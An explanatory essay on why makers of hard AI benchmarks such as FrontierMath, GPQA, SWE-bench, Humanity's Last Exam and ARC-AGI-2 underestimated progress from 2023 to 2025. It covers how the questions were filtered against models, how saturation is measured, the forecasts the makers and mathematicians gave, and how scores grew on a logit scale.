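# Why the makers of hard AI benchmarks underestimated progress, 2023 to 2025

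## How hard benchmarks are made and when they count as saturated

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give every system the same tasks and report the share each one gets right, so anyone can compare systems with each other or across years. Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to go through the same life cycle. David Rein, who co-wrote one of the best-known benchmarks, told Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that models typically do very poorly on a new benchmark, developers then improve them, and the scores eventually reach "saturation", where there is little left to gain.

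By the start of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam that researchers built in 2020 to be harder than earlier tests. Between 2023 and 2025, several teams built tests meant to stay hard for years, but models came close to solving some of them much sooner. Proposed causes include how the makers chose their questions, a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, better tools, leaked questions and training aimed at the tests. It is unclear how many makers misjudged the pace, since some published no forecast and at least one team expected very fast progress.

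### Building a hard test

A hard benchmark needs tasks that defeat current models, but Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *SWE-bench* that the answers must also be easy to verify. These demands conflict, and most teams settled on much the same compromise. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it as a "familiar recipe": text-only tasks, output that is easy to grade, and problems that take a human expert several hours.

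Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) document the whole process in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They recruited nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They offered a $500,000 prize pool, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Each question had to be original and unambiguous, with a short answer that a web search would not turn up, and its writer had to supply a worked solution.

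Before a writer could submit a question, several leading models tried it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. If a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by altering the number of options. This step, filtering against models, keeps only the questions that current models answer wrongly. More than 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

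Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its writer tighten it. In a further round, the organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. The team published 2,500 questions and kept a separate set private. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it had already been exposed to the public ones.

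The test's launch score, meaning the best model's score at publication, was very low. Of the models that Phan and colleagues ran on the full set, OpenAI's o1 did best, with 8.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7%. The team acknowledges that the scores are low partly by design, because the filter was meant to remove questions such models could already answer.

### The tests and how they are graded

SWE-bench (October 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report faults in it. A model receives a real bug report or feature request and the whole codebase, and must edit the code to resolve it. The graders apply those edits and run the project's own tests. At least one test that failed before must now pass, and the tests that already passed must still pass. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects and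 kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, came with changes to the tests and ran without errors. They did not screen the tasks by having a model try them. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) recounts that some of the tasks had vague descriptions or overly specific tests, and that OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified.

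GPQA (November 2023), short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that web search isn't enough for someone without the training. A sample question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a library of test software from the UK government, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculate that uncertainty, and pick the option that exceeds it. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing earns about 25%. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports that PhD-level experts score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%.

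Both 2023 teams designed their benchmarks against models of GPT-4's generation. Rein estimates that the first models able to write a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, appeared around then. The date is approximate because he worked it out on the spot, partly from a trend line. Models of this generation answered almost immediately, without the long trained reasoning of later ones, and could take in only a limited amount of text. The version of GPT-4 in the SWE-bench experiments had room for about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the average codebase had 438,000 lines. A simple search program therefore chose which files the model saw, and with a limit of 27,000 tokens it found none of the right ones in almost half the tasks. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct files, cut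 down to the lines around the true fix, it resolved only 3.4% of the issues.

FrontierMath (November 2024) is a set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check against the key. The problems vary more in difficulty than the benchmark's reputation suggests. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4, added in July 2025, is research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in the lower tiers and 50 in Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that those 50 can take experts weeks. OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, supports the project.

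Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025), created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers over a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact short answer. A language model grades each reply against the answer key, allowing harmless differences such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

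ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) needs no specialist knowledge. A task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer counts only if the whole output grid is right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles, and the scored sets include only puzzles that at least two people solved. Testers took 2.7 minutes per task on average, though the paper on the next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives about 5 minutes for ARC-AGI-2 and 30 seconds for the original ARC-AGI of 2019.

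### Saturation and the score ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its attainable maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stagnation" for cases where top models bunch together far below the maximum. This happened with ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, when the leading entries all scored between about 1% and 3%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% on the test as noise, so the scores could not rank those systems, even though the test was almost entirely unsolved.

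Matching human performance does not saturate a benchmark. Models that score 70% and 85% on GPQA have both passed the PhD-level experts, but the scores still show which model is better.

The score ceiling, meaning the highest score a perfect solver could get, is often below 100% because makers of hard questions make mistakes, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. If a 200-question multiple-choice exam has the wrong option marked as correct on 10 questions, a perfect solver loses those 10 points and scores 95%. A model can score higher only by repeating the key's errors, either through luck or because it has already seen the key. An ambiguous question lowers the ceiling by less than a wrong key does. If two readings are equally good and the key accepts only one, a perfect solver still gets the point about half the time.

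Chance further narrows the range of scores over which a benchmark can rank models. For a model with score *s* on *n* questions, the standard error (roughly, how much the score would vary on a fresh set of similar questions) is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). At 95% on 200 questions, this is 1.5 percentage points, and two models near that level must differ by about 5 points to pass the usual 95% confidence test for a difference. Even a model at 90% is therefore not clearly separable from a perfect solver at 95%, so the exam stops ranking the best models a few points below the ceiling. This estimate is cautious because the formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, and comparing their answers question by question can detect smaller gaps.

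Akhtar and colleagues build an even more cautious saturation index on the same formula. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This turns 200 questions into about 14 and raises the required gap in the example to at least 16 points. They find saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied. When they vary this setting, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changes, but fewer than a quarter of them stay in the same one of the index's five bands. I would therefore trust the order much more than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

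The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling because no better estimate is available, so a benchmark can look saturated when models are only stuck at a low score.

GPQA Diamond now counts as saturated on any reading of the definition. According to *GPQA Diamond* by Vals AI, a company that runs such tests, the top three models had scores between 94.70% and 95.45% on 1 September 2026, a spread of about one and a half questions out of 198. The company no longer runs the test on new models.

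FrontierMath shows how far undetected errors can lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June update that addressed errors in 42% of them. If a third of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 67% on the old version. A flawed test can still be informative below its highest achievable score, as a post from NYU (New York University) on mistakes in GPQA argues, because a model that knows more will still tend to score higher. The errors become a problem when the leading models get close to that score and nobody knows what it is.

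The saturation horizon is how long a benchmark's makers expected, or implied, it would last before saturating. Few makers put a date on it, so readers often have to infer it from the wording. Jimenez and colleagues, for example, wrote that SWE-bench's difficulty made it "useful for gauging LM progress in the long term", which implies a distant horizon but no particular year. A benchmark saturates at its ceiling, which can be below 100%. The 200-question exam stopped being useful at about 95%, so someone waiting for a perfect score would never see it saturate.

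## What the makers expected and what happened

The evidence of how long people expected hard benchmarks to last varies in precision. The Humanity's Last Exam paper includes a dated forecast, while FrontierMath's reviewers only remarked in passing on how it would fare. For most other benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GPQA, the only clues are the design and a phrase or two of framing. Verdicts on a phrase such as "the long term" are softer than verdicts on a dated forecast, because the phrase is too vague to be proved wrong.

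### A dated forecast for Humanity's Last Exam

When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8.0%. They called it "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of 2025". They gave no probability, and they could have defended the statement even if the best model had reached only 45%. Still, they had warned readers that the best score could rise sixfold within a year.

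Models had gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks in a short time, and the team expected the same pattern again. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) gives some of that history. AI systems took five years to surpass humans on ImageNet, an image-recognition challenge that began in 2010. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, was considered solved after one year. Researchers replaced it in 2019 with the harder SuperGLUE, and models matched human performance on it within two years.

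The abstract of Humanity's Last Exam calls it the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", meaning that there would be little point in writing another of the same type once models could pass it. The phrase, like the name, could be misread as a prediction that models would take a long time to pass the exam. The team added that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

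Whether the forecast came true depends on whether scores achieved with tools count. Phan and colleagues measured the launch scores without web search or code. The best result of that kind by the end of 2025 was 41.0%, which Google reported in November for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends extra computation on each answer. In December OpenAI reported 36.6% for GPT-5.2 Pro without tools and 50.0% with web search and Python, which equals the forecast's threshold but doesn't exceed it. In July xAI had reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy with tools, but only on the questions without images, which leaves out about 14% of the exam. All of these are the companies' own figures.

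The forecast came true five months early on the text-only questions with tools. On the full exam, models matched it with tools and fell nine points short without them. The comparison without tools seems the fairest, because it repeats the conditions of the launch scores. By that measure, the team would be a few months too optimistic about the pace of progress, since Anthropic reported 56.8% without tools for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Few forecasts in this field have come so close. This one overestimated progress, while people usually accuse benchmark makers of underestimating it.

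Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores close to zero are not strong evidence of progress, because models sometimes guess right on questions they had earlier failed. The starting score of 8% is therefore less reliable than it looks, but the rise to 41% is much too large for lucky guesses to matter.

### FrontierMath and Terence Tao's remark

Epoch AI published no comparable forecast for FrontierMath. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath*, the launch announcement of 8 November, that none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems, even with ample thinking time and a Python environment for testing ideas. They expected the benchmark to "become increasingly valuable as AI systems advance", and they planned regular evaluations and more problems with the same mix of difficulty. These plans suggest that they expected to use the benchmark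 for some time, but they didn't say how long.

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics) in 2006, came closest to giving a number. He called the problems "extremely challenging" and said, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." Timothy Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, was more guarded and gave no time horizon. He said that the questions he looked at were outside his area, that he had no idea how to solve them, and that they seemed to be at a different level from the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

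Besiroglu and colleagues record that both men had reviewed "some of the research-level problems in the benchmark", but most of FrontierMath is easier. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, told Pillay that about 25% of the problems were at the level of the IMO, half required graduate-level education in mathematics, and the hardest 25% were at the frontier of research on their topic. Tao was talking about the hardest quarter, which Epoch AI later called Tier 3. Wolf's short news summary, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025), also applies the remark to Tier 3.

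In December 2024, six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored 25.2%. o3 could reach 25% without solving many research-level problems, so the score did not show that Tao's estimate of "several years" was wrong. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes a tally from Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, of the problems that models had solved. About 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions came from heuristic shortcuts instead of real mathematical understanding.

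o3's score of 25.2% on 300 problems means it solved about 76. If its correct answers followed the same split, about 30 were in Tier 1, 38 in Tier 2 and 8 in Tier 3. By Besiroglu's proportions, the three tiers had about 75, 150 and 75 problems, so o3 would have solved roughly 40% of the easiest tier, 25% of the middle one and 10% of the research-level one. This is only an illustration, because Glazer's tally covers several models, but it suggests that at the end of 2024 AI still could not solve most of the problems Tao had in mind.

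According to Scientific American, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of FrontierMath by April 2025, and Epoch AI then moved on to a harder fourth tier. Wolf reports that o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score in July 2025, at 6.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored zero. He also quotes Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, who thought some problems would be solved within 5 or 10 years and others might take 50. It isn't clear from Wolf's summary whether Pak meant the benchmark's problems or mathematics more broadly.

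In October 2025 Epoch AI published a newsletter titled "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models" (listed on its *AI in math* page). In December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

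Between these scores, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. Two of the remaining 43 are public and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. These changes cannot explain most of the rise. Even if all 19 of those problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the old set, and the best model in July 2025 scored 6.3%.

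Tao's estimate of "several years at least" therefore turned out to be too long, since it can hardly mean less than two years and models took about 22 months. Tier 4 is harder than the problems he had reviewed, so a model that solves nearly all of it has very probably solved most of Tier 3 too. He thought that, without a real domain expert, the problems could be solved "in the near term" only by a semi-expert such as a graduate student, perhaps working with a modern AI and "lots of other algebra packages". FrontierMath already gave models Python, and Epoch AI's current setup includes libraries for symbolic algebra and finite fields. He didn't foresee that a model would so soon solve the problems without the graduate student.

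The makers said at the time that they were surprised too. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, described o3's score as "far better than our team expected so soon after release", as Pillay reports. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, recounts a conversation the day after the announcement in which Glazer said he was also shocked and now expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and win an easy gold medal. By the time o3-mini was available, the post's author thought they had both read too much into the result, since that smaller public model got 20% with eight tries per problem, and 32% with a Python tool.

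These reactions are better evidence of a misjudgement than anything in the launch announcement, because Sevilla explicitly stated the team's expectation and said that o3 had beaten it. Unlike Tao's remark, they also concern the whole benchmark, including the easy problems. Besiroglu's comment to Pillay in the same month is a hint of how far off Epoch AI thought a full solution was. He expected any system that could solve FrontierMath to get close, "within a couple of years", to automating many other domains of science and engineering. Since he linked the two events so closely, he probably didn't expect a full solution in 2026.

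### Four mathematicians on automating research

Around the launch, Epoch AI also published interviews with Tao, Gowers, Richard Borcherds (another Fields Medallist) and IMO expert Evan Chen. Their predictions are often quoted beside Tao's remark, but they are about when AI would be able to do most mathematical research without human oversight, which means choosing problems and discovering and proving new theorems. FrontierMath problems, by contrast, have known answers that a program can check. Epoch AI notes that solving them is not quite the same as constructing original proofs.

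All four agreed that full automation was possible in principle. Borcherds gave the most specific timeline. He ruled out the coming year, thought it almost certain within a century, and settled on "about ten years or so". The width of that range matters more than the ten-year estimate. He also distrusted mathematicians who claimed that AI would never manage certain things because it doesn't really understand. Strong chess players had told him the same about computers 20 or 30 years earlier, and the limit they predicted never appeared.

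Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. He thought people would first need a lot of experience working alongside it. He allowed that full automation might be possible within a decade, but only with massive investment in something like a Manhattan Project for mathematics. His three-to-four-year forecast runs to late 2027 or 2028, so it remains open, unlike his remark about FrontierMath.

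In the interviews, Chen and Tao both pointed to a shortage of material for models to learn from. Tao said that many research areas have only about "a dozen papers with relevant concepts and information". He also thought that current models were very bad at learning from a failed attempt, partly because mathematicians publish their best proofs and not the dead ends that came before. If these obstacles were as serious as they sounded, models should have needed some time to solve research-level problems. Epoch AI mentioned that reinforcement learning on models' own chains of reasoning, which OpenAI had used for o1, might get around these obstacles. None of the four interviewees had raised this possibility.

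Gowers had already been surprised in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at close to gold-medal level on IMO problems, which he called "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI's later results on Olympiad problems shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected the programs to get that good that quickly. Some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to use them, and found that they could do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months. Tao told the magazine that 2025 was the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks".

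That is still the hybrid stage he had described, with people in charge. Epoch AI wrote in January 2026 that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems their makers had meant to be solvable only by top human experts. Models had also solved several open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though Epoch AI cautioned that it was hard to judge how important those problems were or how hard anyone had tried to solve them before. The mathematicians underestimated progress on closed problems. It is too early to tell whether they also underestimated progress on research, for which they gave their longest time spans.

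### Horizons implied by design

Jimenez and colleagues offered SWE-bench in October 2023 as a gauge of progress "in the long term". Their best model with ordinary file search, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By December 2024 OpenAI was reporting 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The clean-up removed faulty tasks that had held down scores on the original, so results on the two sets are not directly comparable. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the Verified version because of flawed tests and because models had been exposed to the tasks in training.

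The November 2023 paper by Rein and colleagues presents GPQA mainly as material for experiments in scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to get reliable answers from AI systems that know more than they do, rather than as a benchmark that would stay hard. Such an experiment needs questions that a skilled non-expert cannot check alone, even if models answer them correctly. A model that outscores the human experts may even make the experiment more realistic. The design therefore implies a fairly long useful life for oversight experiments, but gives very little indication of how long GPQA would serve to rank models.

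Scores on GPQA rose quickly at first. The strongest GPT-4 setup scored 39% when the benchmark launched. Anthropic reported 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored about 78% that September, and o3 reached 87.7% in December. Progress then slowed, and Google reported 93.8% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, regards GPQA as a success. On Epoch AI's podcast in 2026 he argued that it was "only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its launch, even though its makers had finished it before reasoning models in their current form were on the horizon. Scores jumped with o1 but didn't saturate, whereas some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were, in his words, "completely saturated when o1 came out". He credits the effort that went into GPQA. Experts wrote the questions, several other experts reviewed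 each one, and specialists in one field tried the questions from another, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. His colleague Anson Ho had opened the discussion by saying that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that the very good ones last a year or two, which puts GPQA among the longest-lasting.

The date is open to some dispute, because Burnham's "really saturated" refers to the point where nothing was left to measure, and a stricter reader would choose the point where small differences between models could no longer be detected reliably. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 87.7% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and two models near that level need to differ by six or seven points before the gap is convincing. The best models now score about 95%. From December 2024 onwards, the benchmark therefore had room for roughly one more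 convincing improvement, and it was already a poor way to rank the leading models through most of 2025. By the stricter standard, it lasted a little over a year. But it did not look finished at the time. Pillay, writing in the month of the o3 announcement, described GPQA as one of the few recent benchmarks that had yet to saturate, and quoted Michael Chen of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in favour of continuing to use it.

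For years after the original ARC-AGI puzzles were published in 2019, very few systems solved a significant share of them. Then o3 scored 76% with a lower computing budget and 88% with a higher one, as Second Thoughts reports. François Chollet, who created the test, called it "a genuine breakthrough in adaptability and generalization". In the same month he predicted that ARC-AGI-2, still in preparation, might bring o3's score below 30% even with a large computing budget. The leading entries in May 2025 scored no more than about 3%, so Chollet had slightly underrated how hard the new test would be for the models of the day.

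Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. Almost no system could do well on the test in May 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% that December and an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, both in results that ARC Prize verified. Chollet and his colleagues had not predicted when systems would solve the test, but anyone who took the earlier 3% score as a sign that this was far off would have been badly wrong.

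Two other teams saw models beat their expectations before they published. METR designed RE-Bench in 2024 to simulate real machine-learning work, with seven engineering tasks that both people and AI agents attempt. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told Pillay that the team had expected agents to solve problems only up to a certain size and to fail almost completely beyond it. Instead, agents with enough time and resources could often get close to the median human engineer in the study. On one task, making code run faster on specialised hardware, they beat the best engineer. METR cautioned that its participants may not represent the peak of human performance. Wijk already expected that a harder test would eventually have to replace RE-Bench.

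MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed together, came after most of these misjudgements, and its makers knew about them. The AI has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can run as often as it likes. The makers could raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, in principle up to millions of lines. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the project, said on the podcast that he had first imagined it as a really hard benchmark, but that models had already saturated many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest task they could definitely complete was rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. He concluded that even someone who tries to allow for progress "might still be underestimating it", and he declined to predict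 when models would complete the remaining tasks.

Burnham asked whether this wasn't "a win for benchmarking". He thought a benchmark already saturated on release was still worth having, because it turns a vague impression of what models can do into a number. That is a fair defence of the work, but the forecast was still wrong, and the MirrorCode case suggests that knowing about past underestimates is not enough to prevent new ones.

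### Scores over time

The table lists the makers' expectations and the results, with a later high score and its date in the last column. Many of the scores come from company announcements, and testing conditions vary, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Benchmark | Launch score | Stated or implied horizon | Passed 50%, then 80% | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, October 2023 | 1.96% | "Long term", no date | By December 2024; November 2025 (both on the Verified set) | 80.9%, November 2025 (Verified) |
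| GPQA, November 2023 | 39% | None for ranking models; built for oversight experiments | March 2024; December 2024 | 95.45%, September 2026 (Diamond) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, November 2024 | Under 2% | No date from Epoch AI; "several years at least" from Tao for the research-level problems | 50% after December 2025 | 40.3%, December 2025 (original set) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | 6.3% | No date | Both by September 2026 | 97.6%, September 2026 (corrected set) |
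| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | 8.0% | Over 50% by the end of 2025 "plausible" | 50% reached in December 2025 with tools, passed in April 2026 without | 56.8% without tools, April 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | About 3% | No date; o3 perhaps under 30% | December 2025; February 2026 | 84.6%, February 2026 |

Scores generally rose faster on the later benchmarks. SWE-bench took about two years to go from 2% to 80%, and ARC-AGI-2 took less than a year to go from 3% to 85%. FrontierMath's fourth tier lasted 14 months. GPQA's two years are more impressive because its scores started much higher than the others and had less room to rise.

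### Who misjudged the pace

Epoch AI underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Its director and its lead mathematician both admitted they were surprised by o3, and the harder tier that Epoch added in response saturated in little more than a year. Tao also underestimated progress, though his remark about research-level problems held up for longer than the o3 headline suggested. METR's team underestimated agents on RE-Bench. Jimenez and colleagues probably underestimated progress on SWE-bench, if by "the long term" they meant more than two years, but the evidence is weaker because none of them gave a number.

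Phan and colleagues' forecast was roughly right. They assumed their benchmark would fall about as fast as earlier ones had, and on the least generous reading they were off by a few months. GPQA's makers gave no forecast, but the test stayed useful for one to two years, depending on how strictly one defines saturation, and Burnham is right that few tests from 2023 did better.

Hardly any of the makers clearly overestimated the pace of progress. Phan and colleagues did so slightly if results with tools are excluded, and Glazer seems to have done so for a while after seeing o3's score, when he expected AI to win an Olympiad gold easily. Of the makers who said what they had expected, the one team that wrote down a date came closest.

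## Choosing questions that current models and most people fail

Makers of hard benchmarks mostly judged a question's difficulty by whether the best models of the day and capable people got it wrong. These are reasonable signs of difficulty, but they don't measure how long a question will stay hard.

When a model gives a wrong answer, the benchmark's maker learns that the question is beyond the model, but not how far beyond. A model of GPT-4's generation might miss a physics question because it lacked the relevant fact, or because it answered at once and made a mistake in a calculation that needs ten lines of working. Developers can fix the calculation mistakes without teaching the model any more physics, and a single change in training that did so would make many supposedly hard questions easy at the same time. When makers design questions to defeat GPT-4-era models, their expectations of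 what will be hard stay tied to the weaknesses of that generation.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham described three such jumps. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do most of the easier question-answering and language tasks. Reasoning models then saturated some mathematics benchmarks, and more recently coding agents began to complete software tasks that benchmark makers had chosen because they seemed hard. Anyone who tests questions shortly before such a jump will probably make them too easy, however carefully they test.

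### Filtering against models

Phan and colleagues used the most systematic filter when they built Humanity's Last Exam. They tested each question with an image on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and each text-only question on those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Three of the six models were early reasoning models, so Phan and colleagues had already seen some of the coming progress when they wrote their forecast, which may partly explain why their forecast was better than most.

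Fewer than one in five of the roughly 70,000 logged attempts produced a question that passed the model check. The attempts probably include repeated tries at the same question, because writers could see when a model had succeeded and change the wording or the numbers. Writers who work this way have little reason to continue once the models fail, so their questions may end up only slightly too hard for the models. The prizes gave writers some reason to make their questions harder, as the organisers paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. But the model check was only pass or fail, so a question the models nearly solved passed just like one they could not begin to solve.

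Phan and colleagues wrote that the launch scores were low "partially by design". The scores were still above zero because models don't give the same answer every time, and the team kept questions that models sometimes got right instead of filtering harder.

Suppose a model always fails 60 of 100 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 40, so it scores 20% on average. The maker runs the model once and throws out the questions it gets right, which is about 20. The model failed all 80 that remain, so the maker could truthfully report a score of zero. But about 20 of those 80 are questions the model has an even chance of solving. If someone runs the same model again, it will solve about 10 of them and score about 12.5%, even though nobody has improved it.

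More rounds of filtering shrink the effect. If the maker keeps only questions that the model has failed three times, about 5 of the 40 shaky ones remain, and the model scores about 4% on the next run.

The same reasoning covers a new model that played no part in the filter. Let *p* be the filter model's chance of solving a given question and *q* the new model's chance. A question survives with probability 1 − *p*, so the new model's expected score on the survivors is the average of *q*(1 − *p*) divided by the average of 1 − *p*. This simplifies to

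*q̄* − cov(*p*, *q*) / (1 − *p̄*),

where *q̄* and *p̄* are the two models' average scores on the unfiltered questions. The covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is large when the two models find the same questions easy. In the example both models are the same one, the covariance is 0.06, and the formula gives 0.20 − 0.06/0.80 = 0.125, as before.

If the covariance is zero, the filter does not change a new model's score. shash42 warns about this case in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*. If a maker keeps only the 30% of questions that a leading model gets wrong, the benchmark launches with a score of 0%. A new model that is no better overall, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would then score 70%. shash42 acknowledges that real models' mistakes are not independent, and that many of the discarded questions may really have been easier. The post claims only that some of this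 randomness could make scores grow faster than ability.

The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam show how large the effect was there. In fresh runs on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used to filter the questions, so chance and later edits to the questions account for most of these points. xAI's Grok 2 had not been used in the filter, yet scored only 3.0%. It should have done far better than the other models if its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs. The models of that generation evidently failed on much the same questions, which is the opposite of the case shash42 warns about.

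The launch score of 8.0% also comes from a run that o1 made after the filtering, so it already includes the kind of gain that took the imaginary model from zero to 12.5%. This effect therefore cannot explain why the best score without tools rose to 41.0% by November 2025. It matters more when a benchmark's maker reports the filtering run itself as the launch score.

Filtering also selects for some property that makes the surviving questions harder, an effect that repeated runs do not reveal. The maker may not know what that property is. shash42 advises makers to identify it, because later gains will probably come from models getting better at handling it. If a filter based on models that answer quickly mainly keeps questions with long calculations, then the benchmark largely measures long calculation, whatever its title, and scores will jump as soon as someone trains a model to do long calculations.

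### Why low scores can rise so fast

Percentage scores are a misleading measure of progress near zero. Suppose every question on a test is equally hard. The usual statistical model for exams uses an S-shaped curve to convert the gap between an AI's ability and the questions' difficulty into its chance of solving each one. The curve is nearly flat when the AI is far too weak, steep when ability and difficulty are about equal, and flat again when the AI is far stronger.

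Converting a score to its logit straightens this curve. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the logit is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It is 0 for a score of 50%, about −3.9 for 2%, and about +3.9 for 98%. When ability grows steadily, so does the logit, unlike the percentage.

If the score on a test starts at 2% and rises by 2 logits a year, it reaches 13% after one year (a logit of −1.9), 53% after two and 89% after three. The pace in logits is constant, but the score rises 11 points in the first year and 40 in the second, so an observer would probably describe this as a slow start followed by a breakthrough.

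A pace of 2 logits a year is realistic. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools rose from 8.0% in January 2025 to 56.8% in April 2026, or about 2.2 logits a year. The table shows the same calculation for the other benchmarks, using the scores given earlier. GPQA is missing because guessing gets about 25%, so its logits aren't comparable with the rest.

| Benchmark | Launch score | Later score | Months between | Logit gain per year |
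|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% | 80.9% (Verified set) | 25 | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Under 2% | 40.3% | 13 | At least 3.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 3% | 84.6% | 9 | 6.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% | 97.6% (corrected set) | 14 | 5.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 56.8% | 15 | 2.2 |

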